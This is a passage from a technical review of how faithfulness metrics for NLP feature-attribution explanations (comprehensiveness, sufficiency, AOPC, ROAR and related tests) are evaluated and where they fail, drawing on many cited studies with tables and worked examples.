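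Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree with the conclusion but find the argument for it too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the fall in the prediction, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random starting values of the model's weights.

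A word's comprehensiveness score can depend on how the model handles the mask token that replaces it. When a classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary, masking the word leaves only the mask token, which the classifier never saw in training. Suppose that two training runs both give "superb" a probability of 0.98 for "positive", but one gives the mask token alone 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90. The comprehensiveness of "superb", which is the drop in probability when the word is masked, would be 0.48 for the first model and 0.08 for the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

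Hase and colleagues then measured how much the way of removing words matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, sentence pairs and film reviews, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They compared five ways of removal:

- cutting the tokens out of the text
- replacing them with the mask token
- setting their embeddings to zero
- blocking the network's attention to them
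- averaging the predictions over likely replacement words

The removed tokens were the same each time, so any difference in accuracy came from how they were removed. Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered accuracy the least. For BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on the same data, cutting tokens out lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over likely words, which sounds the most natural, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

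Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, adds a damaged copy of every example to the training data. The copy has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the original's tokens, chosen at random. The resulting models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones on damaged inputs, but an average of 0.7 points less accurate on intact inputs across six datasets.

This training changed the metrics a lot. Hase and colleagues ran a random search that tried many sets of words for each text and kept the best one. On sentence pairs, the rationales it found for ordinary BERT models had an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, meaning the models were slightly more confident with a fraction of the words than with all of them. With Counterfactual Training, the best sufficiency the search found was 15.4 points. Extreme confidence on a few leftover words therefore seems to be partly an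 effect of unfamiliar input.

The next table compares LIME with Integrated Gradients on comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for ordinary models and for models with Counterfactual Training.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | Integrated Gradients, ordinary | LIME, Counterfactual Training | Integrated Gradients, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 82 | 34 | 75 | 43 |
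| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 52 | 17 | 36 | 12 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 48 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 34 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 40 | 16 | 29 | 12 |

LIME stays ahead on every dataset in both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its lead in comprehensiveness shrinks by between a third and a half. Unfamiliar inputs therefore exaggerated the difference between these two methods without reversing their order. This is some reassurance about older rankings, but LIME again had an advantage because it removed words the same way the test did, by blocking attention.

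### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator removes the parts that a method ranks highest from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Since the new model was trained on damaged inputs, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed parts carried information. The evaluator compares this drop with the drop from removing random parts.

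This test doesn't work well when words are redundant. Suppose reviews contain both "great" and "superb", and a method correctly reports that the model uses "great". When the evaluator removes "great", the new model learns to use "superb", and accuracy stays high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are removed. A result no better than random could therefore mean either that the method is unfaithful or that the data are redundant.

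Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted the test to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and dealt with this problem by recalculating the scores after each round. They mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain the model, calculate new attributions, and repeat. When the retrained model relies on "superb" instead, a faithful method will rank that word highly and the next round will mask it. On an artificial dataset where four of the 16 features were informative but redundant with one another, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, and plain ROAR did not.

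Madsen and colleagues summarised each result as the area between the accuracy curve for random masking and the curve for the method. A score of 100% means that accuracy fell at once to its level for fully masked text, 0 means that the method did no better than random masking, and a negative score means that it did worse. For RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients beat the plain gradient on long film reviews (35 to 25) and on sentence pairs (57 to 51), but it came last on three artificial question-answering tasks, with −28 on the hardest. Scores also depended on the model, and Integrated Gradients scored −14 on the same sentence pairs for an older recurrent network. They concluded that they could make no general recommendation and that practitioners had to measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

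Retraining introduces another error because the evaluators calculate importance scores for the correct label, so the choice of deleted words can reveal that label. Suppose that "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and a method marks it as important only there. After it is masked in those reviews, any remaining "and" perfectly identifies a negative review, so accuracy may rise. Madsen and colleagues observed such rises, mostly on the artificial tasks. This leak is a practical reason to keep correct labels out of faithfulness tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to do for a different reason.

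A more basic problem is that the retrained model is not the one being explained. After the first round, the recursive test evaluates attributions for a series of new models. Madsen and colleagues accept that it measures a method's faithfulness for a type of model on a task, not for one trained model. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to explain the decisions of a classifier they have already deployed. Even as a benchmark, ROAR may be misleading. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in its scores.

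### Models that expect missing words

Counterfactual training avoids the substitution, because the model that learns from damaged text is also the one people use and explain. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) develop and test this idea in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, they leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they mask a random share of the tokens, between 0% and 100%. Accuracy on intact text did not fall across the 16 datasets they tried, though training took about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two of the artificial tasks.

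One of their checks gives good evidence for the objection about unfamiliar inputs. If every token is masked, only the length of the text is left, and a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most frequent class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than this baseline, while the models trained on masked text matched it.

There is no such standard for partly masked text, so they used a statistical test. It records the distributions of the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then checks whether texts masked in the order given by an attribution method produce unusual activations. Only the models trained on masked text passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, because this kind of test can only reject that hypothesis.

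With these models, Madsen and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens in steps, recalculated the scores after each step, and measured the area between the accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for short film reviews (SST-2) and an artificial question-answering task (bAbI-2). "Signed" rankings put words that support the label first and words that oppose it last, whereas "absolute" rankings ignore the sign. Leave-one-out scores each token by the effect of masking it alone, and beam search looks directly for the masking order that does best on the test.

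| Method | SST-2, signed | SST-2, absolute | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | – | 41.1 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Gradient | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
| Gradient × Input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that masking-based methods are consistently the most faithful. The table only partly supports this, since leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients tie on bAbI-2. The sign of the scores matters more on SST-2, where leave-one-out loses two thirds of its advantage over random masking if it ignores the sign. A signed ranking removes the words that support the label and leaves those that oppose it, which can push the model to the opposite answer. A study that compares one method's signed scores with another's absolute scores is therefore partly comparing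 sign conventions. Signed Gradient × Input, a common default, did worse than random masking on SST-2.

The choice of remedy also affects how the methods compare. On bAbI-2, Integrated Gradients scored 42% and the plain gradient 58% under recursive retraining, but in the later test they scored about the same, at 98% and 96% on the same relative scale.

Leave-one-out and beam search predictably do well, because they measure or maximise the quantity used to score them. Similarly, Hase and colleagues had found that random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. If deletion scores were the same as faithfulness, a search for the best set of words could replace attribution methods, given enough computing time.

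Masked fine-tuning has to happen before anyone uses the model, so it can't help with a classifier that is already in service. It also relies on a mask token, which models that write text from left to right usually lack. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the idea from fine-tuning to pretraining and to models that generate text. Their Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, learns language by restoring masked tokens, with masking rates from 0% to 100%. A mask therefore comes to stand for "no information at this position". The score of token i is the fall in the logit of the output when a mask replaces that token:

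αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

Faithfulness can be divided into two conditions, validity and agreement. Validity requires the model to have been trained on inputs altered in the way the test alters them. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of an alteration within a stated tolerance. Training with masks satisfies the validity condition with a moderate loss of performance. Steerling-8B, which was trained this way, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

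How well the scores match changes in the prediction still depends on which alterations are tested. "Great" and "superb" each have a single-word score of 0, but these scores fail to predict the effect of masking both words. Even a model trained on masked text can combine words in a way that single-word scores don't capture.

### Erasing words in part

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, change the test instead of the model. They object that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the words in a rationale alike, so two methods that pick the same top five words get the same result even if they score those words very differently. They also think removing whole words is too drastic. Their soft version removes part of each token's embedding, in proportion to the token's score.

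Let aᵢ be the score of token i, between 0 and 1. For soft sufficiency, each number in the token's embedding survives with probability aᵢ and otherwise becomes zero. For soft comprehensiveness, it survives with probability 1 − aᵢ. A token with a score of 0.8 thus keeps about 614 of its 768 numbers in one test and about 154 in the other. Zhao and Aletras then compare the fall in probability with the fall for an input of zeros:

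soft sufficiency = 1 − (fall with important parts kept) / (fall for all zeros)

soft comprehensiveness = (fall with important parts removed) / (fall for all zeros)

They count falls below zero as zero. Unlike in *ERASER*, higher is better for both.

To test the new metrics, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one rated the profile from a real method higher than a profile of random scores for the same text. They used five attribution methods and four datasets. Comprehensiveness rated the real method higher 39% of the time in its ordinary form and 53% in its soft form. For sufficiency, the figures were 35% and 46%. The soft versions did better on average, but on news articles soft sufficiency managed only 29%, compared with 39% for the ordinary version. Random choice would favour the real method half the time, so even the best of these averages is poor. Either the metrics barely detect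 faithful scores, or the real methods were often no more faithful than random ones, and the count can't show which explanation is correct.

It is also unclear whether soft erasure solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since a classifier doesn't encounter words with half of their embedding set to zero in ordinary text. If a method gives every token a score of 1, soft sufficiency keeps the whole text and soft comprehensiveness erases all of it, so these useless scores get a perfect 1 on both metrics. The result therefore depends on how an evaluator rescales the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1.

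One of Zhao and Aletras's examples may show this effect. For a news story about a softball game, Integrated Gradients gave nearly equal scores to all the tokens, and it did no better than random scores on the ordinary metrics. On the soft versions, it got 0.997 for comprehensiveness and 0.962 for sufficiency, while random scores got 0.003 and 0.315. Zhao and Aletras consider this a success, because the model may have weighted all the words equally. But nearly equal scores close to 1 would get the same result whatever the model had done.

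### The range of possible scores

Even on inputs that the model can handle, a deletion score is hard to read on its own, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show in a paper for a 2025 computational linguistics conference. They use the version of AOPC that removes one token at a time. For comprehensiveness the highest-scoring tokens go first, and for sufficiency the lowest-scoring ones do. Consider two linear models with four features, all equal to 1:

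f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

f₁ and f₂ both output 1, and the coefficients of each are its correct attributions. Removing features from f₁ in order of importance lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so its comprehensiveness, the average of these falls, is 0.75. For f₂ the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but f₂ gets a better score because it relies mostly on one feature.

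The best possible comprehensiveness score also depends on how a model combines features. Edin and colleagues replace the sums with pairs of features. If either feature in a pair is enough, as with "great" and "superb", the best score in their example is 0.6. If the model needs both features in each pair, the best score is 0.925.

Real models differ just as much. Edin and colleagues took 339 short Yelp reviews, tried every possible deletion order for each, and recorded the highest and lowest AOPC. The upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, so a score of 0.25 is nearly the best possible for the RoBERTa model but mediocre for the BERT model. The limits also varied between reviews for the same model.

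Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

In the review with "great", "superb" and "film", the limits are ⅓ and ⅔, so a ranking that puts "film" last scores 1 and any other ranking scores 0.

Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the orders one token at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. Keeping five was enough for most datasets, but news articles required 1,000. With five orders kept, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor.

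They tested eight attribution methods on four types of classifier, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The table shows how closely the rankings before and after normalisation agree, measured by Kendall's coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if half of all pairs swap places.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
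|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rankings of models changed more than rankings of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. Model rankings changed most for comprehensiveness on AG News (0.25), where more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places. Edin and colleagues list eleven earlier studies whose conclusions may not hold because they compared models by unnormalised scores. The list includes the study by Hase and colleagues, but their comparison of LIME with Integrated Gradients doesn't depend on comparing models.

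The method rankings are stable partly because of the arithmetic. For one model and one text, normalisation shifts and scales every method's score by the same amounts, so it can't change their order. Only rankings by average score over many texts can change, because normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Someone choosing between methods for a single model can therefore usually skip the compute-heavy search. But normalisation doesn't make text with deleted words any more like the text the model was trained on. Edin and colleagues found the limits by masking words in ordinary classifiers, so the limits may depend on how those classifiers process sentences with missing words.

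## Studies that test the faithfulness metrics themselves

Normalisation corrects the scale of a metric, but the metric may still rank explanations in the wrong order. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which two metrics contradict each other. Four attribution methods scored the words of "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" for the same classifier. Sufficiency ranked word omission, a version of leave-one-out, first and LIME last. The two methods swapped places under another metric, the share of top-ranked words that must be removed before the predicted class changes.

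### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues grade metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric F prefers the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this would require pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, but Chan and colleagues use pairs in which one is only very likely to be. The "faithful" explanation comes from a real attribution method, picked at random from LIME, word omission, and two versions each of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The "unfaithful" explanation gives every token a random score between 0 and 1. They reason that real methods at least use information from the model, whereas random scores do not.

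They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (short film reviews, long film reviews and news) and two classifiers (BERT and a smaller convolutional network). The table shows averages over the datasets. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
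| Correlation of scores with probability as tokens return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of deleting each token | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of top tokens to delete before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top token changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Most of the failures behind the 8.1% in the last row are ties, not cases where the metric rated random scores higher. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so the metric usually gives both profiles the same score, which counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and needed few runs of the model. But for BERT, comprehensiveness failed to score the real method above the random one in almost a quarter of the pairs. That error rate may be acceptable for an average over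 thousands of texts, but it is too high for judging a single explanation.

These figures also rely on the assumption that the real attribution methods are more faithful than random ones. Chan and colleagues prove that if this assumption fails with probability ε, the estimate is off by at most ε. For example, if one in five of the "faithful" profiles were no more faithful than its random partner, the true diagnosticity of comprehensiveness for BERT could be between 57% and 97%. Chan and colleagues expect ε to be small, but signed Gradient × Input did worse than random masking in one of the masking tests described earlier.

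The choice of methods may also help some metrics, since word omission and LIME hide words just as the metrics do.

In Zhao and Aletras's similar comparison, the ordinary versions of both metrics scored below 50%, so a metric's diagnosticity is not fixed. Diagnosticity is also a lenient test, because telling LIME from random numbers should be easier than telling whether LIME or Integrated Gradients is more faithful, which is the comparison users need.

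### Models with edited facts

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) constructs pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations without assuming that any explanation method works. Zaman and Srivastava change facts in a language model, mostly by stating the new facts in its prompt, so that two versions of the model give the same answer for different reasons. For example, a version in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer should both answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation that she is a researcher is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Another task asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit turns countertops into fruit and grapes into furniture, the answer is still two, but the fruits counted are now the countertop and the kiwifruit.

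The explanations here are sentences, so the study doesn't test comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Most of the metrics it does test work similarly, by altering the reasoning a model writes before its answer and measuring how much the answer's probability changes. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes inserts errors. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, which should not change the answer. CC-SHAP instead calculates Shapley-based attributions for the answer and the explanation and checks whether they match.

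The table shows the share of pairs in which each metric preferred the faithful explanation, for two models with seven and nine billion parameters.

| Metric | Fact checking, Qwen 2.5 | Fact checking, Gemma 2 | Object counting, Qwen 2.5 | Object counting, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
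| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The Filler Tokens metric was right in 82% of the fact-checking pairs for one model and 28% for the other, so a good result on one model is weak evidence of a good result on another. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, but it was never far above chance. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, no metric was significantly better than chance.

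In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. Their conclusions were milder in the version they published that November, where they reported that performance varies across tasks and models and that Filler Tokens did best overall.

The study's findings match those of Chan and colleagues on metrics that only record whether the answer changes. The version of Filler Tokens that does this scored 0.008 on fact checking with Qwen, compared with 0.82 for the version that uses the change in probability. Ties are probably the reason here too.

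Edited models are also an imperfect standard, because an edit can fail. Zaman and Srivastava checked for this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The faithful explanation should have the lower perplexity, and on fact checking it nearly always did. On a task about analogies between capital cities and countries, it had the lower perplexity in fewer than half of the pairs, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may often be wrong for that task.

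### Higher scores for the same explanations

A metric can also fail when people try to score well on it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores while leaving the explanations as they were. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

Their method relies on damaged texts being easy to recognise. They trained a BERT classifier to detect whether an input is an intact text, a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale, and which label the rationale was for. They then wrapped this detector around an ordinary model. The wrapper returns the original model's prediction for an intact text. It gives the rationale's label a probability of 1 for a rationale alone and 0 for a text without its rationale.

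Suppose a model gives "I like this movie. The acting is great." a probability of 0.7 for "positive", and 0.4 after the rationale is removed. Comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the wrapper, the probability after removal is 0, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, although the prediction and the rationale are the same.

The table shows comprehensiveness for film reviews and for MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset. Each rationale consists of the top 10% of tokens.

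| Scores from | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, wrapped | MultiRC, ordinary | MultiRC, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

With the wrapper, random scores did much better than LIME without it. The paper has identical figures for random scores on film reviews and on BoolQ, probably through a copying error, so MultiRC is the safer evidence. On film reviews, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4, and sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average because the ordinary model was already confident when it saw a rationale alone.

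A little algebra shows why the trick works so well. Since high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, one can combine them by subtracting:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = [m(x) − m(x without r)] − [m(x) − m(r alone)] = m(r alone) − m(x without r)

The prediction for the real text, m(x), cancels out, so the combined score depends only on the model's outputs for two damaged texts. A model that outputs 1 for one of them and 0 for the other gets the maximum score of 1.

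Some comparisons that use the metrics remain valid despite this. The wrapped model is a different model from the one inside it, and it does respond to damaged text as the scores indicate. Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, and someone comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients on one ordinary classifier is not affected. The scores can mislead people who compare explanations across models or train a model to score well.

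Training a model on masked text prepares it for inputs with missing words, but Hsia and colleagues show that a metric using such a model can still give high scores to unfaithful rationales. They tested EVAL-X, which passes a rationale to a separate model trained on randomly masked texts and checks whether that model finds the right label. Its designers wanted to catch rationales that merely encode a prediction. For each review, Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's predicted label and picked the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. They used nothing else from the classifier. The separate model was right 83.7% of the time with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100 words, about the same as the classifier on full reviews (92.5%). The rationales passed the test even though they contained no information about how the classifier had reached its predictions.

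### What a sufficiency score measures

Even when nobody is gaming the metric, it is unclear what a good sufficiency score means for a single rationale. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) investigate this with human rationales in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. If a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted words carry most of the information, rationales with low scores should be the most useful to learn from.

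The researchers fine-tuned four small transformers (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, with 110 to 160 million parameters) on six datasets. Including variants, there were 14 tasks, which involved detecting arguments, sentiment, hate speech, the relation between two sentences, types of phrase, and types of name. The researchers then used the rationales for training in two ways. The first trained a separate classifier to pick out the rationale tokens. The second, attention regularisation, added a penalty to the training loss when the model's attention weights differed from the rationale.

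Attention regularisation improved the average F1 score in 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. The clearest gain was in BERT's detection of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. But sufficiency did not predict where rationales would help. Across the six datasets, its correlation with BERT's improvement was −0.49, in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.33). The correlation was weak or absent for the other models. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a classifier could find the rationale tokens. With six data points, however, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

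For individual texts, the result was often the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues had expected. The models generally did better on the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores, which should have had the least informative rationales, than on the 10% with the lowest. The difference was 62 percentage points for BERT with attention regularisation on the task where regularisation had helped most. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the metric reflects how the surrounding words affect the prediction, and they rename it "contextual impact".

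Part of this reversal may be arithmetic. Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency from the probability of the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use the predicted label. In a task with two labels, a wrong prediction means that the correct label had a probability below 0.5 for the full text, so sufficiency can't exceed 0.5. The highest scores can therefore come only from correct predictions.

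Even without that result, sufficiency shouldn't be read as an absolute score, because it also depends on the words outside the rationale. Suppose that the rationales of two reviews each give "positive" a probability of 0.7 on their own. In the first review the other words are favourable too, and the full text gets 0.9, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. In the second the other words are critical and the full text gets 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The second rationale scores better only because the rest of its review is critical, so no fixed threshold, such as 0 or 0.1, can separate faithful rationales from unfaithful ones.

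Sufficiency is safer for ranking rationales for the same model and text. The probability for the full text is then the same for every rationale, so the ranking depends only on the probability the model gives when it sees each rationale alone. The rationales should also be equally long, because keeping more words will often preserve more of the prediction. In the hate speech data, rationales with every word that any annotator had marked got lower sufficiency scores, for all four models, than rationales with only the words that all annotators had marked. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that the disputed words are informative, but the difference in length could also explain it.

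As a further check, *Explanation Bias is a Product* by Kamp and colleagues applies both metrics to models that had nothing to learn.

### Metrics that rank explanations in opposite orders

If sufficiency is useful mainly for ranking, it matters whether other metrics give the same ranking. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if there is at least one model, one input and one pair of explanations that the metrics rank in strictly opposite orders. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent with a model that has four features, all present in the input. After rescaling to probabilities, the model gives these outputs:

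| Features present | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 |

For the rationale {2, 3}, sufficiency is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 and comprehensiveness is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. For {3, 4}, sufficiency is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and comprehensiveness is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The rationale {2, 3} therefore scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and {3, 4} scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

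The same model also shows that low infidelity doesn't guarantee good scores on either metric. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the changes in output that a profile predicts and the changes that actually occur. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so a profile with exactly these scores has a perfect infidelity of 0 for single removals. But its top two features, {1, 2}, have a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70, both worse than those of the other two rationales.

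Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three choices that define a metric. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model. The assessment determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one number. They write this as

Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)]

where e is the explanation, ω a comparison, ℓ the assessment and A the aggregation. They call the formula a faithfulness functional and rewrite eight metrics in this form, including these five:

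| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Text without the rationale | Fall in probability | Mean (of one value) |
| Sufficiency | Rationale alone | Fall in probability, with a minus sign | Mean (of one value) |
| AOPC | Text after each of several removals, top-ranked parts first | Fall in probability | Mean |
| Infidelity | Inputs altered at random | Squared error of the predicted change, with a minus sign | Mean |
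| Faithfulness correlation | Text without a random set of features | Actual fall, paired with the sum of the removed features' scores | Correlation |

The minus signs make higher values better in every row. Tests such as ROAR don't fit the scheme, because they retrain the model as well as altering its input.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics give conflicting results because they test different claims. Highlighting a word could mean that the prediction depends on it, which comprehensiveness tests, or that the word is enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. An attribution profile could also be a forecast of how much the output will change, which infidelity tests. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a definite claim, so the choice of metric has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

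### One quantity or several

The competing view is that the metrics are noisy measurements of the same quantity. Diagnosticity depends on this view because its definition assumes that one of two explanations is more faithful regardless of the metric. If this view is right, researchers should look for the most reliable metric or average several.

Faithfulness metrics are noisy, partly because of the effects of unfamiliar input that Hase and colleagues measured. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular metrics correlated only weakly with one another and some depended strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another distortion. Methods can lose different amounts of information when a test alters the input, and the metrics may penalise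 them unfairly for it. The paper proposes correcting for the expected loss. Errors like these need fixing regardless of how the explanation will be used.

The metrics also seem to overlap in what they measure. Five of the six that Chan and colleagues tested gave real methods better results than random scores well over half the time. A rationale of words that don't affect the model's output should do badly on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

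Shanklin and colleagues reject the noise view because their formula reproduces each metric's rankings exactly, which they say means the metrics must define different quantities. This argument is not decisive, because two questionnaires can contain different questions and still measure the same illness. Their numerical example is more convincing, because the two rankings conflict even though every output is known exactly and there is no noise to remove. The earlier classifier min(1, great + superb) shows why better measurement would not resolve the conflict, since "great" is sufficient but not necessary for a positive verdict.

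The example shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in trained classifiers. Still, the two views are reasonably compatible. The metrics may consistently give useless explanations poor scores but rank explanations differently when each is useful in some way, as is usually the case in comparisons of established methods. Averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency would then hide a real difference. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where their results differ, which is sensible on either view.

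Shanklin and colleagues also assume that a model's outputs are enough to determine whether an explanation is accurate. Lyu and colleagues, who compare models to sorting algorithms, want to know about the steps inside the network. Someone with that goal could reject all eight metrics.

It is less clear how far a purpose can determine the metric. Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must notify rejected applicants of the principal reasons for the rejection, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose of these notices supports comparing the rejected applicant with one close to the approval threshold, since the notice should show where the application fell short.

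The purpose doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the figure for credit use, even if it was wrong.

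Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve that problem but cause another. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the goal of helping applicants gives a reason to question the Shapley ranking but doesn't supply a rule to replace it.

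## Experiments in which the important words are known

Researchers would need faithfulness metrics less if they knew in advance which words a model relies on. Zaman and Srivastava tested such metrics by editing facts in language models so that the reasons for the models' outputs were known. A similar approach can test attribution methods directly. Researchers add a word to the training data that reveals the label, train a classifier until it uses the word, and check which methods rank that word first.

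### Planting a shortcut

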